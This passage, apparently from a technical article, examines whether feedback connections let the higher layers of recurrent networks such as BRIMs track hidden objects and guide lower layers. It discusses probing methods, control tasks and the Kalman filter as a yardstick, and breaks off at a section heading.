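# Do Higher Layers Track Hidden Objects, and Do Lower Layers Use What They Track?

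## Layers, feedback and hidden objects: the ideas needed

A sequence model takes in a series of inputs, such as the words of a text or the frames of a video, and predicts what comes next. Nearly all current sequence models are neural networks built in layers. The lowest layer processes the input and each higher layer processes the output of the one below it, so higher layers can represent more abstract things, such as an object rather than a patch of colour. Information that passes upward is called a bottom-up signal. In some networks, a higher layer also sends information back to a lower one while the model runs, and this is called a top-down signal.

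People who build networks with feedback often describe the top-down signal in psychological terms. *Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mittal, Lamb and colleagues, 2020) describes it as "beliefs and expectations based on past experience and short-term memory". Its example is a familiar room in the dark, where expectations guide perception far more than in daylight. Applied to a network, this description is a claim about what the top-down signal represents and what it does, which an experimenter can test. Hidden objects are well suited to such a test because the experimenter knows where the object is but the input does not show it.

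### A ball behind a curtain

Suppose a ball rolls from left to right at a steady speed, passes behind a curtain and comes out on the other side ten frames later. The model receives one frame at a time and must predict the next. While the ball is in view, the current frame shows its position, and comparing that frame with the previous one gives its speed. While the ball is behind the curtain, every frame looks the same. To draw the ball at the far edge of the curtain at the right moment, the model must retain information that the ball exists, what it looks like, and enough about its motion to determine when it will reappear.

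A model can predict where the ball will reappear by storing its last visible position and speed (position 10, speed 3 per frame) and calculating the new position when it is needed. Or it can keep a running estimate of the position and update it at every frame (13, 16, 19). Both methods may produce identical predicted pictures. Training on next-frame prediction doesn't directly favour the running estimate either, because while the ball is hidden, a correct prediction is just another picture of the curtain. Losing track of the ball increases the prediction error only in the frames around its return.

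In psychology, object permanence is the understanding that a hidden object continues to exist. *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (Traub, Becker and colleagues, 2023) reports that human infants show it from about two months, but that deep-learning systems of the time still largely failed at it.

### Stacked layers and the way back down

The plainest network for this job is a stacked recurrent network. "Recurrent" means that each layer has a state, a list of numbers, which it carries from one time step to the next. Mittal and colleagues write the standard version as

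$$h_t^l = F^l\left(h_t^{l-1},\; h_{t-1}^l\right), \qquad h_t^0 = E(x_t), \qquad y_t = D(h_t^L).$$

Here $x_t$ is the frame at time $t$, the encoder $E$ turns it into numbers, and $h_t^l$ is the state of layer $l$. The learned function $F^l$ computes that state from the state of the layer below at time $t$ and layer $l$'s own state at time $t-1$. The decoder $D$ turns the state of the top layer, $L$, into the prediction $y_t$.

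In a two-layer network, when the curtain covers the ball at frame 5, layer 1 combines the picture of the curtain with its own state from frame 4. Layer 2 then combines the result with its own state from frame 4. Both layers have a memory, so either could be carrying the ball's position. If only layer 2 carries it, layer 1 can't use it, but the decoder can still draw the ball correctly because it reads layer 2.

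A top-down connection adds one more input:

$$h_t^l = F^l\left(h_t^{l-1},\; h_{t-1}^l,\; h_{t-1}^{l+1}\right).$$

Layer $l$ now also reads the state of the layer above it from the previous time step. The delay is necessary because the upper layer's state at time $t$ depends on the lower layer's, so it does not exist yet when the lower layer is computed. Tang and Lu (2026) give the same reason in *Turbo Connection* for running their feedback links from one word to the next: a link within a single step would be circular, and the model would have to rerun its layers several times to settle it. The delay also means that information moves slowly down a tall stack. If only neighbouring layers are connected, a change in layer 4 takes three time steps to reach layer 1.

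Designs differ in how the downward signal enters. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a small network with 27 million parameters that solves Sudoku and mazes, and Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, give its two updates as

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\; z_H + x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\; z_L).$$

The low-level state $z_L$ updates several times, each time with the high-level state $z_H$ added to the input $x$, and then $z_H$ updates once. These equations have no explicit mechanism for adjusting the strength of the downward signal from $z_H$ according to how good the input is. Other designs include such a mechanism, usually attention.

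"Top-down attention" has another meaning in vision research. *Top-Down Visual Attention from Analysis by Synthesis* (Shi, Darrell and Wang) uses the phrase to mean attention guided by a task. For example, a person asked about the dog in a picture looks at the dog and ignores the cat. The paper's model also sends a signal from higher layers to lower ones, but that signal carries a goal, while the signal of interest for the ball behind the curtain carries an estimate of where the ball is.

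### Attention: mixing several sources

Attention is a way for one part of a network to take a weighted mixture of information from several others. The part that receives produces a query, a list of $d$ numbers that acts as a description of what it is looking for. Each source offers a key, which the mechanism compares with the query, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. The formula is

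$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The product $QK^\top$ scores how well each key matches the query, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive attention weights that add up to 1. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

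In the network of Mittal and colleagues, a module in layer $l$ can draw on the layer below at the current step, the layer above at the previous step, and a "null" source that contains only zeros. In an invented example, when the ball is in view, the null source scores 0, the layer below 2 and the layer above 1, which gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. When the ball is behind the curtain, the scores are 0, 0.5 and 2. The weights become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the mixture comes mostly from the layer above. The query comes from the module's own previous state, before the new frame affects it, so on the first frame of the curtain the shift must come from the keys. The blocked frame produces a key that matches the query less well.

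A weight of 0.74 is a source's share of a mixture. It doesn't indicate the size or content of the value it multiplies, and later computations may discard the result. The weight therefore doesn't measure reliance, which is how much the model's prediction would change if someone altered or removed the source.

### Why a standard transformer has no downward path

The transformer, the design behind today's large language models and many video models, uses attention to look back over the sequence. Layer $\ell$ at position $t$ reads the outputs of layer $\ell-1$ at position $t$ and at earlier positions. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, define the set of past states that can reach a given layer as

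$$\mathcal{R}(t,\ell) = \{(t',\ell') : t' < t,\; \ell' < \ell\}.$$

Information in a transformer can move only forward in time and up through the layers. If a twelve-layer model works out the ball's position in layer 8 while it processes frame 5, only layers 9 to 12 can read the result at later frames. Wang and colleagues call such a result "depth-frozen". The restriction makes transformers efficient to train. Because no layer depends on a higher layer at an earlier position, the model can process all positions of a training sequence at once.

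A standard transformer passes information only upward through its layers, which is a problem when a state needs frequent updating. If the new state depends on the old one and the new input, $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, then $s_t$ must sit at least one layer above $s_{t-1}$, and after enough steps the model runs out of layers. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) make this argument in general form in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, and earlier experiments fit it. In *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) trained models to give an agent's position on a small grid after 100 random moves, each a step forward, a left turn or a right turn. A standard transformer reached 68% accuracy, while a version in which every layer could read a memory built from all layers at past steps reached 100%.

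*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) used a harder puzzle, in which the model must apply a chain of reshufflings to five items and report the final order. A two-layer transformer solved chains of up to six steps but did no better than guessing at twelve, even with eight times the usual training. A model of the same depth with feedback and step-by-step training solved chains of every length it had trained on, up to sixteen steps.

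A transformer could still predict the hidden ball's position correctly. Mozer and colleagues point out that a whole chain of updates can sometimes be reduced to one calculation. A transformer can make that calculation directly from the frames still in its context. For a ball moving at steady speed, the calculation is its last visible position plus its speed times the number of frames since then. So a model that makes a steadily rolling ball reappear on time may have no running estimate of its position. The grid walk is harder because the effect of "forward" depends on which way the agent is facing by then. A ball that bounces off several other objects behind the curtain would also be a more demanding test than one that rolls steadily.

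Generating text partly makes up for the missing path, because each token (a word or piece of a word) that a transformer emits becomes the next input and enters at the bottom. This returns information from the top layer, but only as much as one token can hold. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, Tirosh and colleagues put the limit at about 17 bits. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) gives a figure of about 15 bits per token, compared with 40,960 bits for an internal state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each. The larger figure is a storage size, and a model may fill only a little of it with useful information. Specifying one of a hundred positions takes fewer than 7 bits, so a single token could carry the position of a single ball, but the token also has to serve as the output.

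A model can get round this by using extra tokens to write out its intermediate steps, a practice known as chain of thought. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that these steps extend what a transformer can compute, and that the gain depends on the number of steps. In the proofs that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) surveys, the model typically keeps track of its state in the generated tokens. These proofs establish what a transformer can do, but a trained model may still fail to use what it has written. In a guessing game reported by Mozer and colleagues, a version of Google's Gemini 3 picked the number 42 in its written reasoning, then replied "lower" when the user guessed 42.

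This substitute is even worse for a model that outputs only video frames. When a ball is hidden behind a closed curtain, the correct frame is the same wherever the ball is, so feeding that frame back in gives the model no information about the ball.

Several recent designs add the missing downward path. Wang and colleagues merge the previous top-layer state with the incoming token, and their billion-parameter models match or approach standard ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text. Tang and Lu run many links from higher layers at one token to lower layers at the next, which raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54% to 100% on judging whether a string contains an odd number of ones. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) also passes back the outputs of individual sublayers. Such feedback conflicts with the parallel training described above. Tang and Lu give up part of that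 parallelism, Wang and colleagues approximate the feedback with repeated parallel passes, and Tirosh and colleagues take the fed-back states from another, already trained model. Better scores are good evidence that a downward path is useful, but they don't show what information it carries.

### Latent states, beliefs and probes

A latent state is a fact about the scene that the current input does not show directly, such as the position of the hidden ball. Fan and colleagues distinguish between an internal state used as memory, to recall past inputs, and one used as a belief state, to track a part of the world that the inputs do not reveal. For example, a record that the ball went in at 10, moving at 3 per frame, is memory, while an estimate that it is now at 25, give or take 2, is a belief. Mozer and colleagues allow a belief state to be either a set of facts or a probability distribution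 over possible worlds.

For testing purposes, a belief is an internal state that represents a latent state, changes as time passes and new input arrives, and guides prediction. The word implies nothing about consciousness. Information alone is not enough, because a number that tracked the ball perfectly but affected nothing would not count as a belief.

The usual tool for finding such a state is a probe. As Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the method, a researcher trains a second, separate model to predict some property from the internal representations of the first. The first model stays frozen throughout. For a position $(x, y)$ the simplest choice is a linear probe:

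$$\begin{pmatrix} \hat{x}_t \\ \hat{y}_t \end{pmatrix} = W h_t^l + b.$$

If the layer's state has 512 numbers, $W$ is a table of 2 by 512 weights and $b$ is a pair of constants. Writing $p_t$ for the true position, the researcher picks the $W$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_t \left\lVert p_t - W h_t^l - b \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the squared error. The second term penalizes large weights, with strength $\lambda$, to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training examples. This method is called ridge regression, and *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) uses it to read latitudes and longitudes from the activations of Llama 2 models. The researcher then scores the probe on held-out examples, often by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average position.

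Such scores can be extremely high. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026), a linear probe on a world model (a network that predicts how a scene will change) recovers a position to within about 1.8 pixels, with an $R^2$ of 0.998. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports 0.9977 for the position of an agent in a two-room arena. But when the representation comes from a picture that shows the agent, the position is not latent, and a high score shows only that the network preserved it. The ball's position should therefore be scored on frames where the curtain covers the ball.

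A position is decodable from a layer if a given probe predicts it more accurately from that layer than a proper baseline does. Choosing the baseline takes some care, because elapsed time alone can be enough to predict where a steadily rolling ball is.

### A yardstick for reliance: the Kalman filter

How much should a model lean on its own expectation when the input is poor? For simple cases control theory has an exact answer, the Kalman filter, a method for tracking something through noisy measurements. It alternates between two operations: it predicts the next state from the last estimate, then corrects the prediction with the new observation. Each comes with a variance, a measure of its uncertainty. Call the predicted position $m$, with variance $P$, and the observed position $z$, with variance $R$. The filter computes

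$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}, \qquad \text{estimate} = m + K(z-m), \qquad \text{new variance} = (1-K)P.$$

The gain $K$ is the share of the disagreement that the filter settles in favour of the observation.

Suppose the predicted position is 40 with variance 4, and the observed position is 43 with variance 1. The gain is 4/(4+1) = 0.8 and the estimate is 40 + 0.8 × 3 = 42.4, close to the observed position. If noise in the picture raises the observation's variance to 16, the gain falls to 4/20 = 0.2 and the estimate to 40.6, close to the prediction. When the ball is behind the curtain, there is no observation of it, so the gain is 0 and the estimate equals the prediction.

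| Input | Observation variance | Gain | Estimate | Change in the estimate if the prediction moves by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view, ball at 43 | 1 | 0.8 | 42.4 | 2 |
| Noisy view, ball at 43 | 16 | 0.2 | 40.6 | 8 |
| Curtain | none | 0 | 40 | 10 |

The last column is reliance in the sense given earlier, and it equals $1-K$ times the change in the prediction. It also corresponds to an experiment in which we change the internal prediction by a known amount, measure how far the output moves, and repeat with worse input. If the lower layer of a network uses the top-down signal as the filter uses its prediction, the same change should move the output more when the picture is noisy, and most when the curtain is closed.

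While the ball is hidden, the variance of the prediction grows because each step adds uncertainty about the motion and no observation reduces it. If each step adds 1, a variance of 4 becomes 9 after five hidden frames. When the ball comes back into clear view, the gain is 9/(9+1) = 0.9, up from 0.8 in the example before it vanished. So the yardstick also predicts that reliance on the internal estimate will drop below its earlier level when the ball returns. A network that only switched between "visible" and "hidden" would return to the earlier level without dropping below it.

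The filter is the best estimator only under strict conditions, such as motion that follows linear equations and noise with known variance. A network has to learn how reliable the pictures are from the pictures alone. The gain also doesn't show the difference between noise and a curtain. Noise degrades the picture of the ball, whereas a curtain gives a sharp picture of something else, which a poorly trained network could take as evidence that the ball has gone. Designers still borrow directly from the filter. For example, the object tracker of Traub and colleagues has a learned gate that blends observation and prediction much as the gain does.

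### Encoded, delivered, used

The statement that a lower layer uses a higher layer's belief about the ball contains three separate claims, and each needs its own test.

The first is that the higher layer encodes the position. A probe can test this, on hidden frames and against a suitable baseline.

Delivery is the claim that the ball's position reaches the lower layer through the top-down connection. To test this, the experimenter has to cut the connection, or replace its signal with one from another video, and check whether the lower layer's information about the ball changes as a result. Finding the position in the lower layer with a probe is not enough, because that layer has its own memory and may have kept the position from before the curtain hid the ball.

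Using the position means that the prediction depends on it. Testing this requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the internal activity. For example, one can shift the encoded position from 40 to 60 and check whether the ball comes out early in the prediction. The test also needs a control condition, such as an equally large change in a random direction, because any large enough change will alter the output.

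Results from other tasks show that the layers where a probe reads information best can differ from the layers where the model uses it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model trained to count shapes. They copied internal activity from a picture with two objects into the run for a picture with one, and checked whether the answer changed from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes read the count with over 90% accuracy from the parts of the model that represent the objects, but copying those parts did not change the answer. In the middle layers, copying did change the answer, even though probes recovered the count poorly.

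Rodrigues and Kang found something similar in the two-level puzzle solver. Linear probes read facts such as violated Sudoku constraints from the high-level state with about 90% accuracy, but removing the directions the probes had found did no more damage than removing random ones. Wiping the whole high-level state at every step lowered the share of correct cells by 19.3%, so the solver used the state but apparently not those directions. The general point is well established. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) traces the remedy of removing the property and measuring what happens to behaviour to work from 2021.

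Delivery gets less attention, and in a network with feedback it is the easiest of the three to assume without evidence. In the stacked network above, the decoder reads the top layer directly. If an experimenter edits the ball's position there and the predicted frame changes, this shows that the prediction uses the position, but the change may have reached the decoder without passing through the lower layer. To test whether the lower layer relies on the higher one, the experimenter has to edit only the copy sent down to the lower layer and leave the copy that the decoder reads unchanged.

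## A two-level network and a probe for the positions of digits

Mittal and colleagues were the first to pose the question in this form. They built a network called Bidirectional Recurrent Independent Mechanisms (BRIMs), whose higher layer feeds back into the lower one. They probed both layers for the positions of moving objects and concluded that the lower layer uses the information in the higher one. BRIMs extends an earlier one-layer design, Recurrent Independent Mechanisms (RIMs), in which a layer consists of several small recurrent networks, called modules, instead of one large one. Each module has its own state and its own learned rule for updating it, and the modules compete to update. The hope is that many scenes also consist of mostly independent parts, so that when one part changes, only some of the modules need to change with it. BRIMs stacks such layers and adds a connection from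 each layer to the one below.

### One time step

The network for the digit experiment had two layers of six modules. At time $t$ the lower layer goes first. Each of its modules uses attention to mix the null source, the encoded current frame and the higher layer's previous state. For module $k$ in layer $l$, the mixture is

$$a_{t,k}^l = \text{Attention}\left(Q(h_{t-1,k}^l),\; K(\varnothing,\, h_t^{l-1},\, h_{t-1}^{l+1}),\; V(\varnothing,\, h_t^{l-1},\, h_{t-1}^{l+1})\right).$$

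Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned functions that produce the query, keys and values, $\varnothing$ is the null vector, and for the lowest layer $h_t^0$ is the encoded frame.

The weight on the null vector determines which modules update. Suppose the six modules give it weights of 0.10, 0.62, 0.21, 0.15, 0.48 and 0.30. The network activates the four modules with the lowest weights (1, 3, 4 and 6), while modules 2 and 5 keep their previous states. Each active module then applies its own update rule to its mixture and its previous state, which gives a provisional state $\bar{h}_{t,k}^l = F_k^l(a_{t,k}^l,\, h_{t-1,k}^l)$.

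After that, the modules within the layer exchange information through a second round of attention. Each active module queries all six modules, including the inactive ones, and adds the result $c_{t,k}^l$ to its provisional state:

$$h_{t,k}^l = \begin{cases} \bar{h}_{t,k}^l + c_{t,k}^l & \text{if module } k \text{ is active} \\ h_{t-1,k}^l & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The higher layer now goes through the same steps. It has no layer above it, so its modules choose only between the null vector and the lower layer's new state.

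These rules limit which modules can keep a running estimate of position. An inactive module can store "position 10, speed 3", but it can't advance the position to 13, so the estimate has to be in modules that are active at that step. Four modules in each layer are active at every step, even when the frame contains nothing useful. An active module may still take little information from the frame. For example, its weights could be 0.10 on the null vector, 0.85 on the higher layer and only 0.05 on the frame.

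### Two digits and four scores

Moving MNIST is a standard set of short videos in which two handwritten digits drift across a black square and bounce off its edges. The network received five frames and predicted the next ten. Mittal and colleagues trained it only on the digits 0 to 7, so 8 and 9 were unfamiliar to it.

The image decoder, which turns the network's state into a picture, read only the lower layer. This makes the network a better test case than the plain stacked one, whose decoder reads the top layer. In the digit network, the higher layer can affect the picture only by way of the lower layer, and with a delay of one step:

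$$h_{t-1}^2 \;\rightarrow\; h_t^1 \;\rightarrow\; \hat{x}_{t+1} = D(h_t^1).$$

Mittal and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the two digits' positions from a layer's state. They did the same for a one-layer RIMs network and for an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps and overwrites.

| Network | Layer the classifier read | Accuracy for both digits' locations |
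|---|---|---|
| BRIMs | higher | 88% |
| BRIMs | lower | 58% |
| RIMs | its only layer | 82% |
| LSTM | higher | 76% |
| BRIMs without feedback | either | not reported |

They concluded that the higher level keeps track of where the digits are, and that its beliefs about their positions drive the lower level, which draws the pixels.

The 30-point gap between the two BRIMs layers is the best evidence for such a division of labour. The classifier reached 82% on the single layer of the RIMs network, which also had to supply pictures, so supplying pictures does not by itself make location hard to read. Adding a second layer seems to have moved the easily readable form of the location to the upper layer.

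### What the lower layer must contain

It is tempting to read the 58% as a sign that the lower layer doesn't quite know where the digits are and has to get this from above. The position of the decoder rules out the simplest version of that reading. The decoder can't draw a 3 in the top left corner unless the lower layer's state specifies the top left corner in some way. Write $p$ for the digits' true positions and $I$ for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Because the decoder computes the picture from $h_t^1$ alone, and no computation can add information about $p$ that its input lacks,

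$$I(p;\, h_t^1) \;\geq\; I(p;\, \hat{x}_{t+1}).$$

So if a person can see where the digits are in the predicted picture, a good enough classifier could find their positions from the lower layer. For example, it could run the decoder and then look for the digits in the picture.

A similar argument holds in the other direction. The higher layer never receives a frame directly, so all its information about the digits came through the lower layer, at this step or an earlier one. It may still improve on that information. When the two digits overlap, a single frame is ambiguous, and remembering where each was heading would help tell them apart. But most frames show both digits clearly, and on those the lower layer must have passed their positions up.

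The 58% may reflect the limits of the classifier. If the lower layer mixes location with shape, so that it represents "top left" differently for a 3 than for a 7, a simple classifier would do badly even though the decoder handles the mixture well.

Another possibility is that the lower layer was often wrong. Several frames into the prediction, the network may have drawn digits in the wrong places, and the classifier may have correctly reported where they were drawn. That would be a problem for the paper's conclusion, because the higher layer would hold the right position but the network would not draw the digit there.

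Timing could also lower the classifier's score. The lower layer's state at time $t$ has to specify the picture for $t+1$, so it may hold a digit's next position. A classifier scored against the current frame would then lose accuracy whenever a digit changed location class between frames.

A fairly easy way to separate the classifier's failures from the network's would be to locate the digits in the predicted pictures and score those positions in the same way as the classifier's answers. The score would give a lower bound on the position information in the lower layer. If, for example, the pictures put both digits in the right place 85% of the time, a classifier that gets 58% from the layer that produces them is missing much of that information.

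### How much the higher layer's 88% can support

The higher layer's score is also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't describe the classifier or the location classes and gives no chance level. If the classes were the left and right halves of the picture and each digit counted separately, guessing would score 50%, and the lower layer's 58% would be barely above chance. On an 8 by 8 grid, guessing would score 1.6% per digit, and 58% would mean that the lower layer's state reveals a lot about where the digits are. The scores also depend on whether both digits had to be right at once. If they did, and errors on the two were independent, the higher layer's 88% would correspond to about 94% per digit.

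*Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021), a later paper with several of the same authors, does state the classes in a task with hidden objects. The model watches a video of objects moving on a 6 by 6 grid, where one object may cover the target, and must name the target's final cell. Guessing uniformly among the 36 cells would be right 2.8% of the time, so the best model's 71.3% is far above chance, but it is only half a point above an ordinary transformer's 70.8%. These models were trained directly on the location task, so their scores measure how well a model can learn to locate the target when trained to do so, whereas the digit probe tests for location information in a network trained only to predict pictures.

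The digits' positions aren't latent either, at least during the first five frames, when the digits are in full view. The ten predicted frames are a better test, because the network receives no new frames and has to carry the positions forward. But a network that takes its own drawings as input still receives a picture of the digits at every step. The paper's separate experiments with noisy images and with a curtain come closer to the hidden-ball case.

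The RIMs score is the hardest to explain if having two levels is what makes the digits' locations readable. RIMs has no higher layer and no top-down signal, yet its 82% is within six points of BRIMs' 88%. Most of what makes the locations readable therefore doesn't depend on having two levels. The gap between BRIMs and the LSTM is larger, at 12 points, but BRIMs differs from an LSTM in having modules, attention between layers and feedback, so the gap can't be credited to any one of these.

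The obvious missing comparison is with the same hierarchy of modules without feedback. Mittal and colleagues trained such networks and compared their performance with that of BRIMs, but they don't report probing any of them for location. The comparison is tricky for the digit network because its higher layer affects the predicted pictures only through the top-down connection. Training adjusts each layer's weights according to their effect on the error in those pictures. If someone removed the connection and left the decoder on the lower layer, the higher layer would never train and would keep its random starting weights.

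This counts in the paper's favour, because if training arranged location neatly in the higher layer, it did so because the arrangement reduced the error in the drawings. But a random layer on top of a trained one can also carry location in readable form, since random mixing sometimes makes a quantity easier for a simple classifier to pick out. A probe of the untrained higher layer would help test whether training was responsible. If that probe scored 40%, the 88% would be good evidence that training had used the downward path to organise location in the higher layer, but if it scored 85%, the 88% would be very weak evidence about feedback. Training the higher layer in a no-feedback network would require moving the decoder to that layer, and the two networks would then differ in a second respect.

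Even a favourable result would not show whether the trained network relies on the higher layer for location. All four scores are also compatible with the lower layer carrying the positions from frame to frame by itself, in its own memory, while the higher layer receives a copy, re-expresses it in a simpler form and sends back other useful information, such as the digits' shapes.

### What later work has added

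Nobody appears to have repeated the location probe, with or without feedback. Later papers have instead tested parts of the idea in other networks.

*Temporal Latent Bottleneck* (2022) comes closest to the missing comparison. Its model has a fast lower level that works through the sequence in chunks and a slow higher level that keeps a summary the lower level can read. The paper compares the full model with a version that lacks the top-down connection. It also replaces the summary with direct access to the last few chunks, and finds that the summary held information from further back. On a task that requires remembering a string of digits and copying it out much later, the feedback-memory transformer of Fan and colleagues lost accuracy once sequences grew longer than 400 steps, while the two-speed model kept perfect accuracy. Both models have top-down attention, so the feedback alone was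 not enough on this task. None of these comparisons identifies the content of the top-down signal, which the digit probe was meant to find.

Other results weaken the case that the second level is necessary. In *RigLSTM*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built a network with a single layer of modules, each of which selects which parts of the input and which other modules to use. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits from 14 by 14 pixel images, fed in one pixel at a time, and tested it on larger images. At 24 by 24 pixels it reached 59.6% accuracy, against 51.4% for BRIMs, and it also beat BRIMs on small colour photographs. The BRIMs figures are identical to those in the 2020 paper, so they appear to be the published scores rather than results from a new run. The test also measures recognition at a new image size, which doesn't require tracking objects.

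In the same paper, Wang and colleagues tested RIMs, but not BRIMs, on videos of bouncing balls, some of which had a curtain. They only partly replicated the advantage of modules. The original code for the task wasn't available, so they wrote their own version and had to use different settings to get its best performance. When trained and tested on videos of six to eight balls, their RIMs network had a higher prediction error than an ordinary LSTM (32.6 against 28.8). When the test videos had a curtain, RIMs had the lower error, by a much larger margin (33.7 against 51.7). A single layer of modules was therefore enough to help with occlusion.

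Some work that builds on BRIMs doesn't test feedback. In *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning*, Santana, Costa and Colombini (2025) use the design to predict what will happen next in Atari games, and reward an agent for reaching situations that the network predicts badly. Their agent outscored an earlier curiosity-driven agent in 16 of 18 games, and they credit top-down signals with helping when the agent needs a long-term plan. But their experiments use a single layer of eight modules, so there is no higher layer to send such signals. *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* is about reuse across tasks, with attention selecting which modules adapt to a new task.

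Whether modules really divide up the work matters for any claim that one part of a network holds its beliefs, and the evidence is mixed. For *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) trained about 20,000 models on artificial tasks with known rules. In the simplest task, the model receives two numbers and must combine them according to one of several formulas, and it has one module per formula. Networks usually did best when the researchers assigned one module to each rule. Networks that had to learn the assignment did only slightly better than one large network without modules. Some of their modules went almost unused while others covered several rules, and the problem grew worse as the number of rules rose from 2 to 32. None of these networks had feedback between layers, so the result doesn't carry over directly to BRIMs. Still, BRIMs also has to learn which module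 does what, and Mittal, the first author of both papers, found that ordinary training is bad at this.

The way modules communicate seems to make a large difference. In the workspace paper, Goyal and colleagues replaced direct exchange between modules with a small shared memory that modules compete to write to and all can read. They report that this improved BRIMs and two other designs. For one of those two, they measured how well the network separated its representations of bouncing balls, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.28 with direct exchange and 0.92 with a shared memory of five slots, but only 0.15 with two slots and 0.35 with ten. A network with modules can evidently still fail to represent each object separately, so the BRIMs classifier may have been reading two digits spread over all six modules.

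*One Model, Two Roles* (2026) describes a network in which two recurrent states run through the same weights but receive the input unequally. The states take on different roles during training, although nothing in the training prescribes those roles. The two layers of BRIMs are far less equal, since only the lower one receives frames and feeds the decoder. We should therefore expect some difference in what a classifier can read from them, whether or not the higher layer's content deserves to be called a belief.

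Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, studied how modules in two successive layers connect. In one version of their network, each of four lower modules could feed only two designated modules among the eight above. In the other, the connections were unrestricted. Inputs of the same class followed similar routes in both versions, so coherent pathways can form across layers without a designer specifying them, at least from lower layers to higher ones.

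The functional parts of a network may not coincide with its units or modules. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examines recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks from cognitive science. In one type of network, the analysis found no separation between tasks in individual units, but in combinations of units it found a double dissociation between two unrelated tasks, meaning that each depended on a part of the activity that the other did not need. This suggests also probing both layers of BRIMs together, which nobody seems to have done. If the digits' positions lie in a combination of activity that spans the two layers, a classifier confined to the lower one would receive only part of it, and the 58% would partly reflect the choice to probe that layer alone.

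## What a probe's score can and cannot show

Suppose a probe reads the hidden ball's position from a network's higher layer with 95% accuracy. The layer may well represent the position, but the probe may instead have calculated it from other information in the layer, or the position may follow from something much simpler, such as the number of frames since the ball disappeared. Even if the layer does represent the position, the rest of the network may not use it. Ruling out these possibilities takes specific comparisons. Mittal and colleagues compared their 88% and 58% only with scores from other trained networks, which rules out none of the three.

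### Random labels

Most of the standard checks come from research on language models around 2019 and 2020. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a score is due to the probe itself. They trained probes to name the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, a language model of the time, choosing among 45 tags. They then built a control task with the same words and tags, but drew one tag at random for each word in the vocabulary. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, it counted as an adverb wherever it appeared. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

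$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the nonlinear probe could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points.

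Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe uses word identity as a shortcut, and that words are easier to identify from the first layer. A layer's small lead in accuracy may therefore come from such a shortcut.

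*Understanding AI from the Inside* still recommends selectivity as the remedy for overpowerful probes, but the measure has had critics from the start. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the ideal model for a control task would only memorise, whereas in real language a word's label can vary, as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, although the paper's other tests suggested that the probe contributed little itself. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone, since the network's activations may also help. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.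 A probe that is complicated or slow to learn needs more bits, so the measure penalises it without a separate control task.

For a hidden ball, the danger is that a probe memorises times rather than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to a similar problem. Its probes predict which internal states from a language model's chain of reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Early states do so more often, so a probe could score well by recognising how early a state comes. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same place in the chain. The real probes beat this control by 0.28 and 0.26 on average in the two models tested, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

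The same control works for the ball. The experimenter shuffles the true positions among videos at the same hidden frame and trains a second probe on the shuffled positions. That probe can learn only where balls usually are at that time, so the difference between the two probes' scores measures how much the layer reveals about the ball's position beyond what elapsed time predicts.

### Untrained networks and raw input

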